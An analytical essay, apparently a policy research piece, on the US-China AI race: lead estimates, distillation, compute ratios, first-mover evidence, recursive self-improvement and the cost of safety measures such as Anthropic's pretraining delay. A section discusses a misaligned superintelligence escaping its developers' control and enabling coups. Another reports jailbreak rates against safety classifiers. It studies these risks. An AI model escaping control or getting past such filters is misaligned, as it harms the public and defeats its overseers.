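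Another weakness of Arena is that developers may be able to tune models to do well there without making them more capable in general, according to research cited by Stanford HAI. SPAR (2026), a research dashboard, found that the measured gap between the countries varies almost fivefold depending on the metric, so politicians can find a credible figure to support a claim of either a close race or a safe lead.

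### What followers gain from the leader

The lead of about seven months is surprisingly small given how much more computing power the United States has than China. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad, according to ChinaTalk. Judging by how capability has grown with compute in the past, that advantage alone should give a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation shortens this lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves it close to the one Epoch measured.

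Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, can save a follower a lot of work. American companies now spend more than half their computing resources on methods related to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many ways to solve a problem and learns from what worked, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A follower that trains on the finished answers can skip much of that trial and error. In one published test, a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics exam rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it trained on 800,000 examples from a larger DeepSeek model. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

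ChinaTalk thinks the total benefit of drafting is somewhat larger than 6.5 months because distillation is only one part of it. Chinese laboratories can also wait a few months and buy training data and practice tasks at a fraction of the original price. They can read about promising methods, pick up rumours from San Francisco, steal secrets, or copy efficiency gains that American laboratories have already proved. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes an earlier case of fast imitation, in which a small academic team came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release.

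The size of the benefit is uncertain. IFP had little evidence to calibrate its figure, and IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* notes that a student model does not always improve when it trains on another model's outputs. Saif Khan, an analyst in Washington, gives an estimate similar to IFP's. He thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, Hindustan Times reports.

IFP's figure of 13 months can also be checked against a different kind of evidence. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year. At those rates, a laboratory with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would have to wait eight to twelve months before it had enough compute to match the leader's present model. That is a little less than 13 months, but some of the fall in required compute may itself come from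 distillation.

### Delaying a release and slowing research

If followers depend on the leader's models, withholding those models can slow the followers too. In an example from ChinaTalk, distilling American models speeds China up by six months, and American laboratories withhold new models for an extra six months. Chinese laboratories then lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the balance between the countries may hardly change.

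A simple calculation shows when this works. Suppose we measure each model by how many months of American progress it represents, and the best model inside an American laboratory is at 30. China starts seven months behind, and would be 13 months behind if it had to work alone.

| Extra delay before release | Best model inside an American laboratory | Best American model on the market | Best Chinese model |
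|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 | 23 |
| Six months, and China loses six months of learning | 30 | 24 | 17 |
| Six months, and China loses nothing | 30 | 24 | 23 |
| Twelve months, and China falls back on its own work | 30 | 18 | 17 |

If China depends heavily on American models, delaying their release by six months leaves the gap between models on the market at seven months and widens the gap between laboratories to 13. If China doesn't depend on them at all, the market gap shrinks to one month, but American laboratories are still seven months ahead in what they have built. A year's delay uses up the protection in either case, because China cannot fall further behind than its own research would leave it. The full effect of a delay would also take time to appear, since Chinese laboratories could keep learning from models already on the market.

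Slowing research is different because it holds back the best American model. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute and on the use of AI to automate AI research would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Sixteen is four doublings, so IFP's figures imply that each doubling of compute is worth a little over three months. American laboratories would therefore lose about three months of lead if they gave up half their compute, and 6.5 months if they gave up three quarters. The larger loss would be almost the entire present lead, though it would be smaller if China also had less to copy.

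These losses are for a single cut, after which American compute keeps growing as fast as before. Under a fixed cap, the losses would increase every year that China's compute grew. So ChinaTalk's argument is good support for longer release testing and a moderate slowdown in research, but much weaker support for an open-ended freeze.

China might also catch up without overtaking. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, a Chinese news outlet paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would make it hard "to truly surpass". A follower that mainly copies would struggle to keep improving after catching up with a leader that had stopped.

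### What more compute could buy

Parrack (2026) reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought. Parrack argues that the few months' lead in research matters less than the compute behind it. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and one leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart.

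More compute lets a laboratory run more experiments at once and use more AI systems as researchers. But some research steps must wait for others, so 3.5 times the compute may make research only about 1.9 times faster at equal capability, close to the square-root rule in Gan's model. An American laboratory could then match its Chinese counterpart's speed with under a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety and security. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many of them, in companies or in the armed forces. Parrack adds that rushing causes its own setbacks, so pacing may reduce overall speed only a little.

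IFP's 16-to-1 ratio compares the compute available to each country's AI laboratories, while Parrack's 9-to-1 ratio compares the countries' total AI compute. If both are right, the top American laboratories control a larger share of their country's AI compute than Chinese laboratories do of theirs. The figure of 3.5 covers only one laboratory on each side, so it leaves out the advantage of having several large ones.

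How much drafting can explain depends on which of these ratios is used. The table below converts each ratio into months, using IFP's figure of a little over three months per doubling, and compares the result with Epoch's seven-month lag.

| Comparison | American advantage | Lead expected from compute | Months left for drafting to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country's leading laboratories (IFP) | 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6 |
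| Each country's AI compute (Parrack) | 9 to 1 | 10 months | 3 |
| One leading laboratory on each side (Parrack) | 3.5 to 1 | 6 months | 0 |

If the best models come from single laboratories working alone, the last row may be the fairest comparison, and compute would explain China's whole lag. China would then be gaining little from drafting, so holding models back would do little to slow it. IFP's ratio makes more sense if ideas and staff move freely among American laboratories, so that each benefits from the others' experiments. ChinaTalk's case for delaying releases therefore depends on a ratio near 16 to 1, while Parrack's case for pacing works with the smaller ratios.

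### How the advantage could fail

Both analyses depend on the United States keeping its advantage in chips. Anthropic cites an analysis that Huawei will produce only 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027, so Chinese factories are unlikely to close the gap soon. Smuggling chips and renting computing power are more immediate threats. Anthropic also cites an estimate of an 11-fold American advantage, which assumes that Washington tightens its restrictions. If the controls failed and IFP's 16-fold ratio fell to four, the lead expected from compute would halve to 6.5 months. Tom's Hardware reports that in late 2026 the Commerce Department instead tightened its rules on foreign data centres, and that the Chinese developer Zhipu had allegedly postponed releases for lack of chips.

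China could also pool its compute. By Parrack's estimate, four Chinese laboratories of equal size would together have more compute than one leading American laboratory. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* describes a hypothetical Chinese national project with 10% of the world's advanced compute, against 15% to 20% for the leading American company. By the square-root rule, the American company's research would then be only 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast. The United States could respond by pooling too, but its companies are rivals and might refuse. Pooling wouldn't be easy for China either. In 2025 Huawei's chips were going to many different developers and had high defect rates, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

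Theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could quickly erase a lead. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal the weights, and cites the research organisation RAND for the view that frontier laboratories are not on track to stop a determined state. Delaying a release doesn't prevent theft, and it gives thieves longer to take a model that nobody else has. Slower research would give laboratories more time, but this would improve security only if they used it for that. This is a serious objection to slowing down, but it also applies to racing, because a country that races with poor security may be developing models that its rival will steal.

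American laboratories are already trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new measures have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says testers' success rate in recovering its models' hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. If these measures last, ChinaTalk's argument changes. China's lag would grow, perhaps towards 13 months, giving the United States more time for careful work. But delaying releases would no longer gain more time by slowing China, because China would already have lost access to the data.

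The measures may not last. Anthropic itself expects attackers to find ways around them, and a grey market in China resells access to Claude. Hiding a model's reasoning also protects coding less well than some other skills, because customers can see the code and most of the model's actions, and a Chinese laboratory can run tests to learn which code works. According to ChinaTalk, coding is where China has learned the most from American models and come closest to the United States. Coding is also the skill most useful for building better AI, so the seven-month average may overstate the lead that matters most.

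A Chinese breakthrough in algorithms would be harder to guard against. DeepSeek has invented widely admired methods for getting more from fewer chips, and Chan testified to Congress that efficiency is much more central to research in China than in the United States, largely out of necessity. Hindustan Times reports that more than half of the top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at a leading conference. Anthropic replies that finding better algorithms also takes compute, because researchers have to run many experiments. ChinaTalk adds that American laboratories copy Chinese advances too. Both points make it unlikely that China would overtake the United States through efficiency alone, but a discovery that stayed secret for a year could still put China ahead.

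### Is China racing for the same thing?

American intelligence agencies concluded in their 2025 threat assessment, which Just Security quotes, that China almost certainly has a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. But a country can become influential by selling cheap models and using AI well in its factories, without being the first to build superintelligence.

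Much of China's behaviour fits this broader aim. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes a strategy that relies on wide adoption and constant improvement rather than "a single breakthrough model". Chinese companies publish many of their models and sell access cheaply. According to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, four of the six most-used models in April 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, were Chinese. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) reports that China is trying to build a self-reliant chip industry and leads in physical AI, while American companies lead in building larger and more sophisticated models.

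Some Chinese laboratories are more ambitious than this. According to AI Under Heaven, the launch of ChatGPT convinced DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that AGI was a good bet. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, predicted in June that China would have a model to match Claude Mythos before the end of 2026. Beijing might restrict the spread of such a model. Trivium China, a research firm, says the government is trying to balance competitiveness, security risk and control, and mentions reported talks between the commerce ministry and leading laboratories about export controls.

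There is strong evidence that Chinese laboratories want to reach the frontier, and they would not stop because the United States had slowed down. The evidence that the Chinese government is racing to build superintelligence is fairly weak, but it might give the laboratories more money and chips if first place came within reach. Their past seven-month lag would then be a poor guide to how long they would take to catch up.

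There is also no agreement on how large a lead would be enough. Anthropic wants 12 to 24 months, and IFP recommends extending the lead to allow time to manage the risks of automated AI research. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking supporters of this approach, on a trip to Washington, how far ahead was far enough. Nobody had a clear answer. Without one, people can use "get ahead first" to justify delaying safety work however large the lead is.

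### One company's lead over another

The American laboratories are much closer to one another than to their Chinese rivals. In March 2026 Anthropic led on Arena with 1,503 points, followed by xAI with 1,495, Google with 1,494 and OpenAI with 1,481. At a gain of 7.5 points a month, OpenAI was just under three months behind Anthropic. Epoch's scores from late 2025 put Google first, with OpenAI less than two months behind, Anthropic three and a half months and xAI between five and six. The confidence intervals for the first three overlap, so their order was uncertain.

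A company that alone held back a model for six months could therefore fall from first place to last in this group. ChinaTalk and Parrack mainly consider limits that slow all the leading American laboratories together, and the advantages they describe mostly don't apply between those laboratories. Export controls do not hold back a domestic rival, and each of these laboratories already has enough compute to build frontier models without copying. A domestic rival would lose something by not being able to study the slower company's releases, but it could still learn from everyone else's.

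ChinaTalk accepts that American labs would lose some revenue in either kind of slowdown, but argues that Chinese companies would not necessarily gain it. If only one American lab slowed down, much of its lost revenue could go to the other three.

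## How much is it worth to be first?

Being first could bring a larger market share, military or political power, or a lead that grows because AI speeds up AI research. In most markets, though, the first company to enter has not ended up as the leader. The other two advantages could be worth far more, but mainly if AI improves very fast, and fast improvement would also make a system built in a hurry harder to control.

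### Market share

Studies from the 1970s and 1980s seemed to show that the first company in a market, the pioneer, keeps a large share of it. Most of them used a database of self-reported business data. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, pointed out that this database left out companies that had failed, and that 52% of the businesses in it called themselves pioneers. Golder and Tellis instead searched old articles and books, preferring accounts written when each market was new. They covered about 500 brands in 50 product categories, and could trace how the first seller fared in 36 of the categories.

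| | Pioneers in the older database | Pioneers in Golder and Tellis | Early leaders in Golder and Tellis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | Left out | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 29% | 10% | 28% |
| Still leading the market | Almost half | 11% | More than half |

An early leader is the company with the largest share when a market begins to grow quickly. On average, early leaders entered 13 years after the pioneer, but IBM sold its first mainframe computer in 1953, only two years after Remington Rand, and dominated the market by 1955. In the 16 categories that began after the Second World War, the median pioneer led for only five years.

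The comparison is somewhat unfair to pioneers. Early leaders had, by definition, already won a market, so some of their later success follows from how they were chosen. Which firm counts as the pioneer also depends on how the market is defined. Xerox was a latecomer to copying machines, behind 3M, but the pioneer in plain-paper copiers. Still, even the pioneers that survived had an average market share of only 19%.

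Tellis told the Los Angeles Times (1996) that what matters is foreseeing a big market and being willing to invest in it. Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi (1998) add in *Late Mover Advantage* that a latecomer can overtake a pioneer by innovating in its product or strategy, as Gillette did in razors.

Some of the reasons pioneers lose apply directly to AI. A follower can often get the same technology more cheaply (drafting). But some advantages of being first apply too. Customers may find it difficult or expensive to switch, and a pioneer can sign long contracts for scarce supplies such as chips. The historical record shows that being first is rarely enough to win a market, but most of these followers arrived years later, so it is a poor guide to whether a company can safely wait three months.

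The lead in AI changes hands quickly. Epoch AI counted 17 changes at the top of its Capabilities Index between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median stay of about seven weeks. This makes each lead less valuable, but also easier to miss. If a company spends six extra weeks testing a model that would have led for seven, and its rivals keep to their release dates, the model leads for only one week. The company may lead again within months, however.

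It is hard to tell how much extra revenue comes with a turn in first place. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, with exceptions such as Anthropic. But revenue figures come out too rarely to show what a seven-week lead is worth. The evidence on use is mixed. Chinese models are popular on OpenRouter despite being months behind, but Anthropic says that businesses have been slower to adopt Chinese open-weight models than closed frontier ones. Customers probably care whether a model is near the frontier, but many seem not to mind whether it is first in a given month.

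### Military and political power

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage only under two conditions. First, military capability would have to increase very quickly. If it improved gradually, other countries could build their own systems and stay roughly level, and could also see the danger coming and interfere. Second, superintelligence would have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a country that could still destroy its enemy's cities could resist that enemy's demands.

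Analysts disagree about the second condition. Some fear that AI could find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligence, and that others expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. New weapons, however clever their design, also have to go through procurement and production.

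Anthropic's claim is more modest and doesn't depend on disarming anyone. It thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, so that China couldn't match a big American advance until 2029 or 2030. In the meantime, democracies could set the rules for AI and strengthen their cyber defences. This is easier to believe than total dominance, but it also makes a delay less harmful. If the contest has no finish line, as Anthropic holds, then a month's delay would shorten the lead by roughly a month. Losing six weeks to testing would do much less damage than in a winner-takes-all race.

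### A lead that grows by itself

Recursive self-improvement could turn a small lead into a decisive one, but only if AI speeds up AI research, the speed-up compounds, followers cannot copy it, and the leader can turn it into lasting power.

There is good evidence that AI already speeds up some of the work. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, in which technical workers reported being 1.4 to 2 times as productive with AI. Anthropic's document on Mythos Preview gives a figure of roughly four times. These are self-reports, and Cunningham and colleagues find their size hard to interpret. AI systems are also uneven at research tasks. They generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging.

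Whether the speed-up compounds is a separate matter. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. But each new idea may be harder to find than the last, so even fully automated research could slow down. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and in their model it happens when:

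*return to research* × *effect of AI capability on research* × *effect of better algorithms on capability* > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. They put the first term at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. (An algorithm is twice as efficient if it needs half the compute to reach the same capability.) They put the last term at about 6.5, using a measure of capability derived from Epoch's index. The middle term must then be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

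They estimate from engineers' reported gains that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared and has been rising. Multiplying the three terms gives about 0.6, so AI speeds up research but could not sustain an acceleration without more people or chips.

This is a rough estimate, and one input can reverse it. The paper lists several published estimates of how fast algorithms improve. Putting each into the formula and leaving the other inputs alone gives a different threshold:

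| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research productivity needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold (the value Cunningham and colleagues use) | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

At the tenfold rate, 9% would be enough. But if research effort has grown much faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort has brought less progress and the threshold is higher. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding rose 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues say that companies could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing what they spend on staff, experiments and AI research assistants.

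An acceleration could also run out. Suppose training a model has two stages that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the compute needed for that stage to zero, training would be only twice as efficient as before. Further progress would then depend on improving the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, and they also warn that research could stall for lack of data, human judgement or compute for experiments.

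Followers could set off the same process. Suppose the leader's progress doubles in speed once its AI reaches a certain level, and a follower with equal resources reaches that level seven months later. In those seven months, the leader makes 14 months' worth of progress at the old rate. Then the follower speeds up too. The gap in capability has doubled, but the follower is still seven months behind, so the leader has seven months to exploit each advance. Copying would shorten that time, and a shortage of chips would lengthen it. Anthropic thinks chips will matter more, and that America's advantage in compute will compound through better algorithms into "a durable lead".

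The final step, from better AI research to lasting power, is the least certain. AI may improve fastest where answers are easy to check, as in optimising code, and more slowly in work that affects the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues show that algorithmic progress could then speed up without a similar increase in the pace of economic growth. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported no effect from AI on their company's productivity or employment over the past three years. Better AI could still bring in revenue to buy more chips, which they treat as another feedback loop, although investors currently fund much of AI companies' spending in expectation of future returns.

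### If the winner loses control

A developer that built a misaligned superintelligence would not benefit from being first. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely developers are to lose control, but they argue that anyone who expects a decisive military advantage should think the risk unusually high. A system that could defeat every army would also threaten the country that built it. It would probably have to improve very quickly to get that far ahead of every rival system, which would leave little time to develop new methods of control, and a race would shorten that time further.

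Katzke and Futerman also expect a race to provoke rivals. A country whose nuclear deterrent was about to become useless might attack the other side's data centres before that happened. They think it would hold back only if it didn't understand the threat, didn't know how far the project had got, or thought it could still win. If China didn't understand the threat, the United States would have no need to race. Secrecy is unlikely to work, because a project of this size would be visible in its power use and supply chains. If China thought it could still win, the race would be so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety.

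Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) are less sure that anyone would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they seem unlikely to risk nuclear war over research that looks harmless. But an obvious intelligence explosion could change their minds. Military AI could also leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and because nobody can count AI capabilities like missiles, both sides might expect to win a war. The other two parts of the "triple risk" are that the United States might be overtaken in a race it encouraged, and that humanity might lose control of AI.

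Katzke and Futerman think even a system that obeyed its operators would be dangerous. The few people who controlled it would have a decisive advantage over their own country as well as over China, so a coup would be much more likely to succeed. An American victory might therefore fail to protect American democracy, even though that is the usual reason given for wanting one.

Aschenbrenner, who does think first place is decisive, had already answered that a country could "cash in" part of its lead for safety work while AI was improving fastest, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. This is a good reason to want a lead, but Rendall and colleagues object that the plan depends on China not attacking first, and on Washington being able to either pressure Beijing into accepting the regime or overthrow its government without unacceptable losses. It also depends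 on Washington wanting such a regime. If Katzke and Futerman are right about preventive attacks, the plan has a further problem, because a lead long enough to leave time for safety work is also the kind most likely to provoke an attack.

A supporter of racing can also reply that a rival's system might be just as dangerous. Katzke and Futerman accept that this argument has weight. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, it should go ahead. But the example does not justify hurrying, because if hurrying doubled the United States' own risk to 20%, the advantage of going ahead would disappear.

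Katzke and Futerman nevertheless think that both countries would prefer to hold back if each could trust the other, a situation they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets nothing. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is greater than one in nine.

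This result depends on setting the payoff for racing alone at 2. If it were 12, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who thinks first place is decisive may well choose a number like 12, but that is only reasonable for a country that expects to keep control of a system it built in a hurry.

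## How much time do careful methods cost?

Careful methods have taken developers anywhere from a few days to several months of calendar time per model. They also require staff and compute, and can make a model less capable and each answer more expensive to produce. These four burdens make up the safety tax. Calendar time matters most in a race because a rival can use it to catch up. The other burdens help a rival less directly, for example when a company runs safeguards on chips it could have used for research.

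### Calendar time before release

The best-known evidence that competition shortens testing is a Financial Times article, *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (April 2025). It reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to assess its new models. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but some of those testing o3, which was about to be released, had less than a week. The newspaper, which cited eight people familiar with the company's testing, linked the change to pressure to release models quickly.

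OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it. This is plausible for tests with a fixed list of questions, since a computer can run thousands of them overnight. Automation helps less with dangers that nobody has thought to look for. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

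Developers have held other models back for much longer. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of Anthropic, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Some of those four months gave software makers time to fix vulnerabilities, so the delay was not for testing alone.

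Anthropic's first delay may have been the most expensive. The company finished training the original Claude in the summer of 2022 but kept it in-house for more safety testing, and partly because Amodei wanted to avoid starting a race. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which started a race anyway and set off a rush of investment across the industry. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that the decision to wait probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine he suspected the decision was right but "not totally clear-cut".

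This example supports the urgency argument, at least in its commercial version, but the loss wasn't permanent. By March 2024 Anthropic had a model that was, by some measures, the most capable on the market. In late 2026 it received 55% of what large companies spent on access to AI models through programming interfaces, compared with 9% for Google, according to Menlo Ventures figures in Zonebourse's *Google bouscule la domination d'Anthropic dans l'IA* (2026). Another company might not have recovered as well.

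### Staff and compute

An outside evaluation can be done with few people. METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or a little over half a year of one person's work, to examine how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

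The evaluation also took up the time of some of Anthropic's most specialised staff. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as believing that the two employees it worked with most closely knew more than anyone about measuring this acceleration at the company. Both spent substantial time collecting and analysing data for the evaluators. A laboratory can't quickly replace people with this expertise, though it can hire more testers fairly easily.

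A company's own safety work needs many more staff. By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, most of the first group came from the teams that train and run its models. Capability research therefore lost experienced people as well as time.

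It is harder to estimate how much compute careful methods use. Gan, for example, had to assume in a model that laboratories use 5% of their compute for safety research. Security can also make compute less convenient to use. Anthropic now requires its staff to train and run its most sensitive models on clusters with tightly restricted access, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Researchers may work more slowly there, even if the number of chips stays the same.

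### Capability lost

Safety training can make a model worse at other things. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang and colleagues further trained reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, to refuse harmful requests. Training on blunt refusals with almost no reasoning made the models much safer, but their average accuracy on reasoning tests fell by about 31%. Examples that included reasoning reduced accuracy by only about 7%, but left the models considerably less safe than the blunt refusals did.

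Later results suggest that much of this loss came from the training method. *STAR-1* (2025) used only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, each with reasoning about why a request was or wasn't acceptable. Safety scores rose by an average of 40% across four tests, while reasoning scores fell by 1.1% across five. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025), Xue and Mirzasoleiman left the original model unchanged and trained a small set of additional weights. This made the models about as safe as retraining the whole model did, with little or no harm to their reasoning.

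All three experiments used open-weight models that are weaker than the current frontier, and they mainly measured whether a model refused harmful requests. Preventing misalignment could require larger sacrifices. Mathur reports that Anthropic now assesses whether a major algorithmic advance is safe and easy to monitor before using it in training. If the company rejected an advance because it made a model's reasoning harder to follow, it would give up whatever capability the advance would have added, while a rival that used the advance would gain that capability.

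### Running cost per query

Anthropic has published figures for two generations of one safeguard. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) are filters that check users' requests and the model's answers, and block material that would help someone make, for example, a chemical weapon. The company trained them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In automated tests, the filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

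The filters increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%, so a company that used 1,000 chips to answer customers would need another 237. They also made the model refuse an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests.

The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), adds about 1% to the computation required. It needs less than the earlier system because a simple probe checks each exchange first and passes only suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier, whereas the earlier system ran a computationally demanding filter on every exchange. The probe uses internal activity that the model already produces. Refusals of ordinary requests fell to 0.05%.

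| | First version (2025) | Successor (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Additional computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Ordinary requests refused because of the filters | 0.38% | 0.05% |

Anthropic measured its own product in both cases, and these filters deal with only one kind of danger. Supervising an AI agent that works for hours on a company's network could cost more per task. Still, an objection to the first version's cost would have been much weaker a year later.

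### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's delay of its next model is a clear recent case of a leading developer choosing to give up time. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large amount of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

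Amodei said that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, caused the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the pause will last until the company has better systems for detecting and preventing misuse.

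Amodei said the delay helped the company move staff to security and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. In a passage quoted by Birchtree's *AI thinks different*, he described that number as typical of what AI tools are finding across the industry. The count doesn't show how many issues were serious, but a laboratory that wants to keep its weights from a foreign intelligence service still has good reason to look for such weaknesses before training a more valuable model.

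Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it will not use the model in research meant to make future models more capable, but staff can use it for safety and security work once the company has approved it for internal use. The wait is meant to give people time to study a new model before the company uses it to help build the next one. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait, which is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require.

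Six weeks is a large share of the leads that Amodei describes. He says the top American developers are usually within "a few months" of one another and their lead over China seldom exceeds six to 12 months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If "a few months" means three, six weeks is almost half the gap between American rivals. It is nearly a quarter of a six-month lead over China and about an eighth of a 12-month lead. The share could easily be larger, since Amodei gave these gaps as the most a leader usually has.

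So the delay could cost Anthropic first place among American companies, but on these figures it would not by itself put China ahead.

Anthropic may lose less than six weeks, for two reasons. Smaller research projects continue during the delay, so the company may start pretraining in January with better methods than it would have had in November. And if it would have held the finished model back for security work anyway, doing that work first saves time later.

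Tech Trenches doubts that the delay was much of a sacrifice, because outsiders never saw the original schedule and cannot check when training starts, and Anthropic decides when its own security is good enough. The blog points out that Anthropic had told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in a share-sale document dated 26 October, so the company presented the same decision first as a business risk and later as safety leadership. But the earlier disclosure also makes the delay more believable, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk, as the blog accepts.

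Anthropic also kept selling new models. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The shares closed 15.9% higher on the day Amodei announced the delay. The rise is only weak evidence that investors expected caution to cost Anthropic little, because funds that track a major share index also had to buy the stock that day.

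### What rivals did in the meantime

Google launched Gemini 4 Neon, a model for programming and autonomous agents, on 18 November, while Anthropic was holding back its next pretraining run, so at least one rival kept releasing strong models. Google DeepMind had supported an industry-wide slowdown in September, but that did not commit it to delaying its own products.

Neon seems to have sold well. Zonebourse reports that OpenRouter users spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's one Sunday, for the first time in 2026. A month earlier, only about a quarter of their spending on the two companies went to Google. The data firm TickerTrends estimates that weekly revenue growth at Antigravity, Google's programming platform, rose from about 6% to 21% after Neon came out.

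These figures are poor evidence of what Anthropic lost by delaying pretraining. The OpenRouter result covers a single day on a single platform. The shift sped up when Neon launched, and Neon costs 25% less than Claude Opus 5.5, so customers had an obvious reason to try it. A model that had started pretraining in November would not have been on sale by the end of that month. If caution lost Anthropic any customers in those weeks, the pause on general releases is a more likely cause. The effect of the pretraining delay can be properly judged only later in 2027, when the model would otherwise have been available.

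### Why a week costs more when progress compounds

A week's delay sets a developer back further if AI is improving faster, and further still if each improvement speeds up the next. The best outside evidence on both is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data, including scores for unreleased models.

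METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement used Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, on which scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable ways of calculating METR's estimate give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny. The 1.4 figure may be lower because the index understated how good Anthropic's older models were, which would make Anthropic's recent progress look faster. Overall, METR judges that the true figure could well be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

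METR also warned that the acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, and not to messier work (reported by Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). But Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so confirmation bias probably doesn't explain the finding.

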